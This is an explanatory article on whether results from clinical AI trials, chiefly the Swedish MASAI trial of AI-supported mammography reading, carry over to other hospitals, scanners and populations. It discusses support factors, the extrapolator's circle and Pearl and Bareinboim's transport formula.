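# Transporting Clinical AI Trial Results to New Hospitals, Scanners and Populations

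## The trial result and the question a new hospital asks

Clinical AI tools are programs that help doctors with tasks such as reading scans or estimating a patient's risk. The best evidence that such a tool helps patients usually comes from a randomized trial, which takes place in particular hospitals with their own machines, staff and patients. Most hospitals that later consider buying the tool were not in the trial. To use the result, they must *transport* it, which means inferring the effect at their own hospital (the target site) from the effect researchers measured at another (the trial site). Statisticians, philosophers of science and clinicians have all studied when that inference is sound.

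Breast screening is an unusually well-documented case. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was the first randomized trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for routine mammograms (breast X-rays) at four screening sites in southwest Sweden, and only 172 opted out of the trial.

### What MASAI compared

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which is called double reading. The MASAI trial compared this with a procedure that used Transpara, a commercial program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes both procedures. After the images were taken, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups. In the control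 group, two radiologists read the examination without AI. In the other group, Transpara gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could display marks over suspicious spots after a first look without them. Radiologists made every final decision, but for the riskiest 1% of examinations they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

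The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whose cancer screening detected, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening did not flag. After 19 exclusions, the analysis covered 105,915 women. The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The raw interval-cancer counts come from a press release by The Lancet.

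| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The last row amounts to a 44.2% cut in reading work.

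### Is the 12% a reduction?

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial. Because the AI procedure removes almost half of the reading work, the trial first tested whether it harms women by more than a limit set in advance, which was 20% more interval cancers than under double reading. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate under double reading was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. Non-inferiority depends on the upper end of that interval, and 1.18, or 18% more interval cancers, is just inside the limit of 1.20. An 18% increase would mean roughly one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

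The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading, as Malmö's radiologists practiced it, does not raise the interval-cancer rate by as much as a fifth, but it does not establish that the rate fell. The Lancet's press release presents the 12% difference as a reduction (reproduced in McDonald, *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*). That 12% rests on a difference of 11 women. If the two procedures were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about two times in five (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, 2026), and in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel calls the difference nonsignificant. A rough calculation from MASAI's own rates suggests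 that a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. England's new screening trial will come closer to that scale, with nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

The rise in detection is statistically much firmer, with a ratio of 1.29 and an interval from 1.09 to 1.51, but its meaning for patients is less clear. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 65 more cancers in that group than in the control group. Some of these may be due to chance. Others probably have counterparts in the control group that nobody has found yet. The rest could be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman. If all 65 were overdiagnosed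 and were excluded from the count, the AI group's sensitivity would drop to about 77%, and more than half of the gain would disappear.

That is the pessimistic extreme, and the tumor types that Hernström and colleagues report are evidence against it. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type that raises the most concern about overdiagnosis. But the largest rise among the invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 versus 67). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint in any of the three MASAI analyses.

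### What randomization settles

We can attribute these differences to the reading procedure because a random number generator chose which procedure each participant got. With random assignment, only chance can make the groups differ at the start, both in things the researchers recorded (the mean age was 55.1 in both groups) and in things they did not. A difference in results too large to be explained by chance must then come from the procedure. A study whose design supports that conclusion about its own participants has *internal validity*.

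The trial estimates an *average effect*, which is the difference between the average outcome if all of these women had gone through one procedure and the average outcome if all had gone through the other. This average can hide differences between types of cancer. AI-supported reading found more invasive cancers of the most common type (204 against 155) and fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40). The lobular numbers are too small to show that AI-supported reading does worse on those cancers. But if the effect does differ by type, a population with a different mix of cancers would have a different average effect, even with the same software and readers.

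The average also measures the effect of adopting the whole procedure in Malmö, software failures included. Transpara failed to process 342 examinations in the AI group. These had ordinary double reading instead, and the analysts rightly kept those women in the AI group. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that such a trial supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested. Randomization does nothing to ensure *external validity*, which means that the effect holds for other people in other places. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has written at length about what would ensure it.

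### Scores, thresholds and accuracy

Transpara outputs a *score*. A *threshold* is a score at which the handling of a case changes; in MASAI, a score of 10 brought in a second radiologist. When a tool simply flags cases above its threshold, lowering the threshold makes it flag more of them, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The 80.5% and 98.5% in the table describe radiologists and software working together, not Transpara alone.

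*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate patients with the disease from those without it. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues counted 72.3 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 examinations at score 10, 4.7 at scores 8 and 9, and 0.2 at scores 1 to 7. The separation is strong, but these figures probably overstate it slightly because the radiologists who decided whom to recall could see the scores.

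*Calibration*, a different property, is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a thousand women a 5% risk of cancer, about fifty of them have it. Transpara's score from 1 to 10 is not a probability, and the MASAI researchers use "calibrated" to mean that the settings should place about a tenth of examinations at each score. In Malmö the split was less even, with 21% of examinations scoring 1 and 7.2% scoring 10. The share scoring 10 directly affects the workload result because each of those examinations needs an extra reading.

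*Prevalence* is the share of examined patients who have the disease. In MASAI's two groups, it was between 6.7 and 7.9 per 1,000, counting cancers from both screening and follow-up.

### Generalizing and transporting

In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, predicts "a general international impact" for the method and says many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce it. The published papers make more cautious claims. The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography device (GE's Senographe Pristina), one AI system and one round of screening. The researchers did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the targeted population had an immigrant background, according to official statistics. Sixteen radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience.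 The Swedish program also recalls few women by international standards, about 2% in this trial.

Lång and colleagues suspect that differences between devices and algorithms matter less than differences between radiologists. MASAI cannot show this, because every image came from the same type of machine. The software also changes, so a hospital that installs Transpara now may well get a different version from the one MASAI tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on the same cancers. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the two versions hardly differed.

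How much each limit matters depends on the population to which the result is applied. Applying a result to the population from which the trial drew its participants is called *generalizing*. In MASAI, nearly every woman who came for screening at the four sites took part, so the result very likely also describes the few who declined. Applying a result to a population that the trial did not sample is called *transporting*.

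Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, make a similar distinction for models that predict disease. Their example is a heart disease model built from patients in Manchester's hospitals. Using it across all British hospitals is generalizing, because Manchester's patients are part of that larger population, though not a random sample of it. Using it in general practice is transporting. Their definition assumes that a single process generates the data in every British hospital, which is a reasonable idealization for a prediction model. But a hospital in Stockholm with different scanners and less practiced readers would be rash to assume this about MASAI, because it needs to find out whether the same process operates in both places. For trial effects, it is safer to treat applying the results to any site the trial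 did not sample as transport, even if the site is in the same country.

### "As accurate here" and "good for patients here"

Suppose such a hospital runs Transpara on its own old mammograms, for which it knows who turned out to have cancer, and finds that the scores separate patients with cancer from those without as well as they did in Malmö. This is *local validation*, and it supports only the claim that the model is as accurate at this hospital as it was in Malmö. The hospital has some reason to expect this result, since ScreenPoint developed the program on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and several equipment makers.

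A model can be accurate at the new hospital without benefiting patients there. Benefit is the difference between patients' outcomes with the tool and what those outcomes would have been without it. That difference depends on several things besides accuracy, including what clinicians do with the output. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women whom Transpara had placed in the riskiest 1%, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. With the software performing identically, radiologists who recalled all 490 would have caused many more false alarms, and those who distrusted it or were hesitant to recall women might have missed cancers.

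The clearest example in Sánchez comes from outside imaging, in a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance, even though the model alone scored 92%.

How a hospital fits the tool into its workflow also matters. Hernström and colleagues compare their 29% rise in detection with rises of only 4–5% in two earlier studies, one of 55,581 women in Sweden and one of 15,953 in Hungary. Those studies used AI in different workflows, for instance to send high-scoring cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Different software may explain part of the gap, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of workflow, but it makes the 29% hard to treat as a property of AI in mammography in general.

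The benefit of an AI system also depends on what it is compared with. MASAI's reduction in work was relative to double reading, and a clinic where one radiologist reads each image has no second reading to eliminate. A claim of benefit also has to specify the outcome. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries cut the time doctors spend on documentation. Such a trial shows a gain in efficiency, but not whether the summaries preserve what the next doctor needs to know.

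Accuracy still matters, because a model that scored at random in the new hospital could hardly reproduce MASAI's gains there. But a model could be somewhat less accurate there than in Malmö and still do more good, if the new hospital's readers miss more cancers without it.

### How few places the trials cover

MASAI is far larger than most trials of medical AI. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 randomized trials from a search covering January 2018 to November 2023. The median trial analyzed 359 patients. Fifty-four of the 86 ran at a single center, and 79 stayed within a single country. Only 22 reported race or ethnicity, and 18 of those were American trials. Gastroenterology was the largest specialty, with 37 trials, 24 of them run by just four research groups.

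Seventy of the 86 trials reported a favorable main result. Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely, so the count may be missing unfavorable trials and the true share of favorable results may be lower. In 46 of the trials, the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as a detection rate. These trials provide less evidence about how patients fared afterwards, even at the trial site.

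Newer counts show some change in the number of centers but very little in the number of countries. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) covers 31 heart trials from 2017 to 2026. Of these, 18 ran at several centers and 27 ran in a single country. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) found 54 randomized trials across medicine, 17 of them in the United States. Trials of generative AI, mostly chatbots and similar language models, are smaller still. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) found 73, with a median of 100 participants.

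A small trial at one center can be sound for that center, but it cannot show even roughly how much the effect varies between hospitals. The studies now in registries seem unlikely to fill this gap soon. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 8,532 registered AI studies, randomized and otherwise, with a median enrollment of 193. Western Europe, North America and East Asia account for 81% of those with a known location. Africa, South Asia and South America together have fewer than 5%, so a hospital in Lagos or Lima that wants trial evidence for an AI tool will nearly always have to transport it from another continent.

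## What must be true for a result to hold somewhere else

Suppose a breast-screening clinic in the United States is considering the MASAI procedure. Its staff know that AI-supported reading found more cancers in Malmö, and they want to know whether it would do the same for their own patients. Cartwright, in *Evidence*, describes this as the step from "it worked there" to "it will work here." Philosophers usually call this step *extrapolation*, which in this context means the same as transport.

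### Two facts that the trial cannot supply

Cartwright and Hardie write the step out as an argument with three premises:

1. The intervention played a positive causal role there.
2. It can play the same causal role here.
3. The support factors it needs are present here, for at least some people.

A *support factor* is a condition that must be present for an intervention to produce its effect. *Causal Inference Across Populations* (Weinberger, 2015) gives the example of a match, which lights when struck only if its tip is dry and the room contains oxygen. A good randomized trial shows that the intervention worked where it was tested, and therefore that some participants had all the support factors. It does not identify those factors or give any information about other sites. The set of support factors must be complete, as *Knowing what we are talking about* (Cartwright, 2013) stresses, since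 even a dry match will not burn at all without oxygen.

This argument concludes only that the intervention will help some people here. The same intervention may harm others, and its average effect may even be negative, so predicting a 29% rise in detection requires stronger premises. Even the limited conclusion requires both of the added premises, and it can be no more secure than the weaker of them. If the premise about American clinics is a guess, the conclusion is also a guess, even though MASAI had 106,000 participants.

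Cartwright and Hardie's main example is a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that included teaching mothers how to feed their young children. Surveys cited in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) found that severe malnutrition among children aged six months to two years fell by at least a third. A similar program in Bangladesh achieved very little. The second premise failed because men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh and the mother-in-law ran the kitchen in many households, so teaching the mother did not change what the child ate. A support factor may also have been missing. Families often used the program's food to replace other meals, so even a mother who controlled the cooking might have lacked the extra food her lessons called for.

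Cartwright and Hardie suggest describing the intervention as educating whoever controls the food, because under that description it could work in both places. Weinberger objects that this is easy to see only in hindsight. "Educate the person who supervises the child" would have fitted Tamil Nadu equally well and might have given different advice for Bangladesh. He also points out that a single equation with separate terms for mothers and mothers-in-law would cover both places, and the failure would then count as a missing support factor. Which premise fails therefore depends partly on how someone describes the intervention. This makes less difference in practice because the failure of either premise undermines the prediction, but the clinic still has to decide what "the MASAI procedure" is before it can ask whether it will work.

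Support factors also determine the size of the effect. Cartwright and Hardie use a simplified equation for the outcome *y* of person *i*:

*y(i) = a₁ + a₂y₀(i) + a₃b(i)x(i) + a₄z(i)*

Here *y₀* is the person's starting level, *x* is the intervention, *b* stands for all of its support factors together, *z* stands for causes that have nothing to do with the intervention, and the *a*'s are constants. Randomization makes the two groups alike in everything except *x*, so the other terms cancel when we subtract one group's average from the other's. The effect that the trial measures is then

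*T = a₃ × (average of b) × (X − X′)*

where *X* and *X′* are the values of *x* in the intervention group and the control group. The average of *b* belongs to the trial site. Suppose *b* is 1 for women who have all the support factors and 0 for the rest. If 80% of women have them in Malmö and 40% have them at the American clinic, the effect at the clinic will be half as large, even though the same equation holds in both places.

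### From image to treatment in Malmö and in the US

In MASAI, the software turns an image into a score, the score changes how radiologists read the image, and the reading may lead to a recall, then a biopsy, then earlier treatment. Each of these steps has its own support factor.

| Link | Support factor | Malmö | Typical US clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to score | Images that the software can rank correctly | Standard mammograms from one type of device | Mostly tomosynthesis, from several makers' machines |
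| Score to reading | Readers who use the score well, and a second reader for score 10 | Two readers as routine | One reader |
| Reading to recall | Readers who act on a new suspicion without recalling too many healthy women | About 2% of women recalled | About 10% recalled |
| Recall to biopsy | Women who return, and a clinic that can test them promptly | Public screening program | Depends partly on insurance |
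| Biopsy to earlier treatment | A diagnosis early enough to change the outcome | Next mammogram after 18 to 24 months | Next mammogram after 12 or 24 months |

The most important difference is that one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the US, so there is no second reading to drop. Reading work fell by 44% in Malmö, but the AI group still needed about 1.15 readings per woman. At that rate, a clinic that now does one reading per woman would have to do about 15% more.

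The score and marks that Transpara shows radiologists have a better chance of helping. The AI group found more cancers with far fewer readings, so the gain probably came from the information the software gave radiologists, and an American radiologist who reads alone could use that information too. It is hard to say how much it would help. A lone reader may miss more cancers than a pair does, which would leave more for the software to find. On the other hand, Malmö's readers were unusually practiced. Sixteen of them did about 171,000 readings during the trial, an average of more than 10,000 each, while US rules require only 960 examinations every two years for a radiologist to keep interpreting mammograms.

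Most American clinics use *tomosynthesis*, in which the machine takes X-ray images from several angles and a computer assembles them into thin slices. This gives the software different input. It also changes how many cancers radiologists find without the software, because tomosynthesis reveals some that a standard mammogram hides. A score that ranks standard mammograms well might rank these images well too, but MASAI did not test that.

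The difference in recall rates could make the software less useful in the US for finding cancers but more useful for avoiding false alarms. Malmö's AI group had about 21 recalls per 1,000 women, and six or seven of those 21 women had cancer. A US clinic that recalls 100 women per 1,000 and finds five cancers has probably already recalled some of the women whom the software would bring to a Malmö reader's attention, which would shrink the gain in detection. But the US clinic also has many more false alarms to eliminate, and a low score from the software might give its readers the confidence not to recall. Reducing false alarms could well be the software's most valuable effect in the US. MASAI is poor evidence on this, because Malmö's recall rate was already low and false positives hardly differed between the groups.

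Finally, American women often have their next mammogram sooner than Swedish women do. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening every two years from age 40 to 74, but the American College of Radiology recommends it every year, and many women follow the yearly schedule. If a reader misses a cancer under yearly screening, the next chance to find it comes 12 months later. Extra detection therefore brings the diagnosis forward by less than it would in Sweden, and there are fewer interval cancers to prevent. MASAI's ratio of 0.88 for interval cancers was measured with a longer gap between screenings.

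A list of support factors is more useful for ruling out a plan than for justifying one. Weinberger makes this point with another of Cartwright and Hardie's cases. An experiment in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved reading scores, and California then cut its class sizes without enough teachers or classrooms. Checking the support factors would have exposed the shortage. But if California had had enough teachers, though fewer per pupil than Tennessee, the check would not have shown whether the plan would work. Similarly, the American clinic can rule out the saving in labor, but it cannot tell from the table how many more cancers it would find.

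It is also hard to know which support factors belong on the list. Cartwright and Hardie recommend a "pre-mortem," in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and work out why. A reviewer on a World Bank blog welcomes the suggestion but criticizes their book for not discussing experiments on mechanisms or differences in effect between groups, which could identify support factors with less guesswork.

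### Why overall similarity is the wrong test

Cartwright and Hardie think it is almost useless to say, as people usually do, that a trial result will hold in any population "sufficiently similar" to the one in the trial. This advice does not specify which similarities count, and if all of them do, hardly any result will hold elsewhere. They cite Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave high-rise public housing. Its researchers wrote that their results apply only to families with similar homes and similar motives for moving. Cartwright and Hardie reply that if the results are that limited, the study may not have been worth doing.

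They also object that such lists mix relevant and irrelevant characteristics without explaining why any are included. A checklist for MASAI might include the average age of the women, the share with an immigrant background, the make of the machines and the number of readers. The number of readers determines whether there is any work to save. The others may or may not matter, and counting how many match does not show which ones do.

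A close match to the trial may not be desirable. The trial's average includes people the intervention helped a lot and people it didn't help at all, and a new site should want more of the first group. An American clinic whose lone readers miss many cancers is less like Malmö than a clinic with excellent readers, but it might gain more.

In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) goes further and argues that framing the problem as one of external validity encourages poor reasoning about evidence. That seems too harsh on similarity as a rough guide. When nobody knows what the support factors are, a hospital that resembles Malmö in every observable respect is more likely to share the unobserved factors too. Cartwright and Hardie would answer that someone still has to explain why the observed features are good indicators. That is fairly easy to explain for a Swedish hospital with double reading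 and the same machines, but no such explanation is available for the American clinic.

### Assuming that an effect carries over

Many doctors use a simpler rule. Proponents of evidence-based medicine advise them to apply a trial's *relative* effect, such as the ratio between two groups' risks, to their own patients unless there is a compelling reason not to. Critics call this *simple extrapolation*. If the American clinic now finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, multiplying that figure by MASAI's ratio of 1.29 gives a prediction of about 6.5.

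In *Rationality and the generalization of randomized controlled trial evidence*, Fuller argues against the rule in response to a review by Post and colleagues that endorses it. The review's main evidence is that relative risks usually vary little among the trials in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. Fuller replies that those trials tend to enroll similar patients and follow similar protocols, so their agreement shows that an effect recurs in similar settings, not that it would hold in different ones. Among 283 trials in leading medical journals, 81% excluded patients because of common additional illnesses and 54% because they took common medicines, and these are the patients to whom doctors most often need to extrapolate trial results.

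Fuller also argues that the rule sets a double standard. Under it, doctors need a compelling reason not to generalize a trial result, but they can generalize it based only on the result itself and a general belief that effects are stable. They must set aside a plausible but unproven reason for doubt, even though the belief that effects are stable is no better supported.

There is still a good case for the default. People's bodies are much alike, so a drug that works by blocking an enzyme will usually block it in patients whom the trial left out. Howick and colleagues report an example from Gordon Guyatt and Paul Glasziou, two leading figures in evidence-based medicine: if a trial excluded everyone over 60, its treatment is still likely to work for a patient of 61. Refusing to extrapolate would also deny helpful treatments to patients whom trials routinely exclude.

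Alternatives to the default have also failed badly. Cardiologists once had a persuasive explanation for why drugs that suppress extra heartbeats should prevent sudden death after a heart attack. But when researchers randomized 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those given one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those given placebo. A doctor who requires a causal explanation before extrapolating any result may therefore end up trusting something less reliable than the default.

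Weinberger defends simple extrapolation differently, using a partly invented example. Suppose 15% of Americans carry a gene that makes cilantro nauseating and nobody in Japan does. Applying cilantro's average effect on Americans to Japan would be a mistake, but applying the separate effects for people with and without the gene would give the right answer. Simple extrapolation can work well when researchers have measured an effect in groups within which it is stable.

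How far to trust the default therefore depends on how much the effects of similar interventions have varied. The default is often reasonable for a drug whose effect has held up across many trials and ages, though there are exceptions. Howick and colleagues mention benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 and killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors prescribed it widely. The default is much weaker for AI in mammography, where detection rose by 29% in MASAI but by only 4–5% in two earlier studies with other workflows. Fuller's complaint that the setting of care can change an effect applies fully to MASAI, though his complaint about unrepresentative patients hardly does, because the trial took nearly every woman who came.

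### The extrapolator's circle

If the clinic cannot assume that the effect carries over, it can check whether the procedure would work the same way there. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem with this approach, which he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To justify the inference, we need to know that the causes at the target site resemble those at the trial site. But if we know the causes at the target site that well, we can work out the effect from them directly, and the trial becomes unnecessary. For example, if the American clinic introduced Transpara and counted cancers for several years, it would no longer need MASAI to estimate the effect.

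Steel's remedy is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the population they have studied, then compare it with the mechanism in the target population only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. They can often compare only the stages close to the outcome, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes a later stage. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals to humans, presents the method as a way to draw inferences that tolerate some relevant differences and need only limited information about the target.

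Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mold that causes liver cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, lays out the reasoning as a chain:

*C → X → A → Y → Z → B → E → cancer*

*C* is exposure to the poison, and the other letters are stages in how the body processes it. Suppose animals and humans are most likely to differ at *Z* and *E*, and that the poison can affect cancer only through *E*. Researchers then need to check only whether exposure changes *E* in humans as it does in animals. If it does, any differences at earlier stages did not block the effect.

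In breast screening, the corresponding bottleneck is recall. A cancer that Transpara scores highly leads to earlier treatment only if someone calls the woman back. So if AI-supported reading led the American clinic to recall more women who turned out to have cancer, the clinic could conclude that its different machines and readers had not blocked the effect, without studying each of them. (Whether the features inside the model count as further stages is a separate dispute.)

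Critics doubt that the method escapes the circle. Weinberger argues that researchers must still assume that the stages they skip are alike. A check at the bottleneck also fails if part of the effect bypasses it. In Malmö, for instance, the time radiologists saved could benefit patients by some route other than recall. Howick and colleagues add that researchers often do not know all the relevant mechanisms, as was the case with the heart drugs, and cannot compare stages they do not know about. But Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls the method the best analysis of extrapolation so far, while suggesting that some extrapolations may not need it.

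Toxicologists have compared the metabolism of many species, so the assumption of similarity in biology is often well supported by evidence. Nobody has a comparable record of how radiology departments differ in their use of AI scores.

### Predicting the effect of something new

Khosrowi's objection is more specific and, for hospitals, more serious. In the aflatoxin case, people had already consumed aflatoxin and some had already developed cancer. The question was whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer, which Khosrowi calls *attributive* extrapolation. A policymaker usually faces *predictive* extrapolation, where nobody at the target site has tried the intervention yet, so there are no data there on how the mechanism responds to it.

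His example is free insecticide-treated bed nets. They prevent malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Before anyone distributes nets in a region, local records cannot show whether people who receive nets hang them up, because nobody has received any. Distributing some nets would answer the question, but it would also bring back the circle, because the nets would have to be tried in the region to predict whether they would work there.

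The American clinic faces the same problem at one link in its chain, the one from score to reading. Its records contain no case in which one of its radiologists saw a Transpara score of 10 and decided what to do. The other links are easier to check. The clinic can run the software on stored mammograms to see how it scores them. It already knows how many of the women it recalls come back, how quickly they get a biopsy and when treatment starts, because all of this happens without AI. Khosrowi's objection therefore affects only one link, but the benefit depends most on that link.

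Khosrowi suggests some partial ways around the gap. Researchers can test a piece of the mechanism in isolation, for example by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Running Transpara on old images is a similar test. Researchers can also ask people what they would do. Villagers may well know that they would fish with the nets, and radiologists may know that they would ignore a score that contradicted their own reading. Khosrowi concedes that people can be overconfident about following instructions and that some have reasons to misreport. He recommends asking several sources, and asking people about their colleagues' behavior instead of their own. A radiologist's forecast of how much a score would change a colleague's decisions is weak evidence, but it is better than assuming that Malmö's readers are typical.

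The clinic could also try the tool for a few months and count recalls. A strict reading of the circle would rule this out, but Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, treats the circle as a matter of degree and renames it the *extrapolator's bind*. Evidence from the target site can replace the trial partly or wholly, and one test of how much the trial still matters is to ask how the conclusion would change if the trial had come out differently. A few months of recalls could show whether the clinic's radiologists respond to the scores, but not what happens to interval cancers, which took MASAI more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to measure even roughly. If MASAI had found 30% more interval cancers in the AI group, the clinic ought to hesitate however good its own recall figures looked, so its decision would still depend heavily on the trial.

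## Calculating the effect in a new population

A clinic that can say how it differs from the trial site can sometimes calculate the effect it should expect, instead of only judging whether the procedure is likely to help. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible. Most earlier writing lists threats, meaning things that may go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) look instead for assumptions that would justify the inference if they were true. They suspect that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

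### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim write the assumptions down as a *selection diagram*. For simple cases, the method goes like this:

1. List the variables that matter and draw an arrow from each one to the variables it directly affects.
2. Add a square, called a *selection node*, pointing to every variable that may come about differently at the two sites.
3. Erase any arrow pointing to the intervention, because in a trial nothing about the patients influences who gets it.
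4. Check whether any square still has a route to the outcome that avoids the characteristics measured at both sites. If none does, the trial's results for each kind of patient apply at the target site.

A very simple diagram for breast screening looks like this:

■ → breast density → cancers found ← reading procedure

Dense breast tissue shows up white on a mammogram, as tumors do, so density affects how many cancers radiologists find. The square means that the share of women with dense breasts may differ between the sites. It connects to the outcome only through density, so knowing the density of the women at both sites is enough to adjust for this difference.

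The strongest assumption in this diagram is that no square points to "cancers found." It means that women with equally dense breasts whose mammograms go through the same procedure are equally likely to have a cancer detected at either site. That is hard to believe for the American clinic considering MASAI's procedure, because the clinic uses different machines and its radiologists read alone. A realistic diagram would include the image and the radiologist's decision, with a square pointing to each. Adjusting for breast density would not account for these differences. If squares point to every variable, the two sites have no known mechanism in common, and the trial cannot be used to calculate the effect at the clinic.

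For complicated diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim use a set of algebraic rules called the *do-calculus* to determine whether the effect at the target site can be computed from the trial and non-experimental data from the target. Bareinboim and Pearl have proved that when this method yields no formula, nobody can calculate the effect without adding assumptions. But placing the squares in a diagram requires knowledge of both sites, and Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for a single population.

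### The transport formula

When the diagram permits it, the calculation is

*P\*(y | do(a)) = Σz P(y | do(a), z) P\*(z)*

- *y* is the outcome, such as a cancer found at screening.
- *a* is the intervention, here one of the two reading procedures, and *do(a)* means that someone assigns it, as in a trial.
- *z* is a characteristic, or a combination of several, such as breast density.
- *P(y | do(a), z)* is the probability of the outcome in the trial among people with characteristic *z* who got procedure *a*.
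- *P\*(z)* is the share of people at the target site who have that characteristic. The star always marks the target.
- *Σz* means adding up the results for all values of *z*.
- *P\*(y | do(a))* is the answer, the probability of the outcome at the target site if everyone there got procedure *a*.

Researchers average the trial's results for each kind of patient, weighting each result by how common those patients are in the target population. They do this for both procedures, and the difference between the two averages is the effect in that population. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a treatment tested in Los Angeles that someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at a given age in both cities, researchers can weight Los Angeles's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

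Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, set out the assumptions behind this kind of calculation. Three matter most for AI tools:

- *z* includes every effect modifier that differs between the two populations. An *effect modifier* is a characteristic of patients, equipment or care that changes the size of the effect.
- Every value of *z* that occurs at the target site also occurs in the trial. This is called *overlap* or *positivity*.
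- The intervention is the same thing in both places.

### An example with breast density

Suppose an AI tool finds 3 extra cancers per 1,000 women with dense breasts and 1 extra per 1,000 among the others. (These numbers are invented.) If 40% of the women in the trial have dense breasts, the trial's average effect is

0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

At a target site where 70% of women have dense breasts, the tool should find

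0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

Researchers who have the trial's individual records can get the same answer by *weighting* them. Here they would count each woman with dense breasts 1.75 times (0.70 divided by 0.40) and each of the others 0.5 times (0.30 divided by 0.60). When there are many characteristics, they use a statistical model to estimate each participant's odds of being in the trial rather than the target population, and weight by the inverse of those odds.

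Even when every assumption holds, a transported effect can be quite imprecise. Suppose the trial had 100,000 women, half in each group, and the tool raised detection from 6 to 9 per 1,000 in women with dense breasts and from 4 to 5 per 1,000 in the others. A rough 95% confidence interval around the transported effect of 2.4 per 1,000 would run from 1.2 to 3.6. The correction of 0.6, from the trial's 1.8 to 2.4, could be anything from about zero to 1.2, because it depends on how much the effect differs between women with dense breasts and the others, and trials usually measure such differences poorly.

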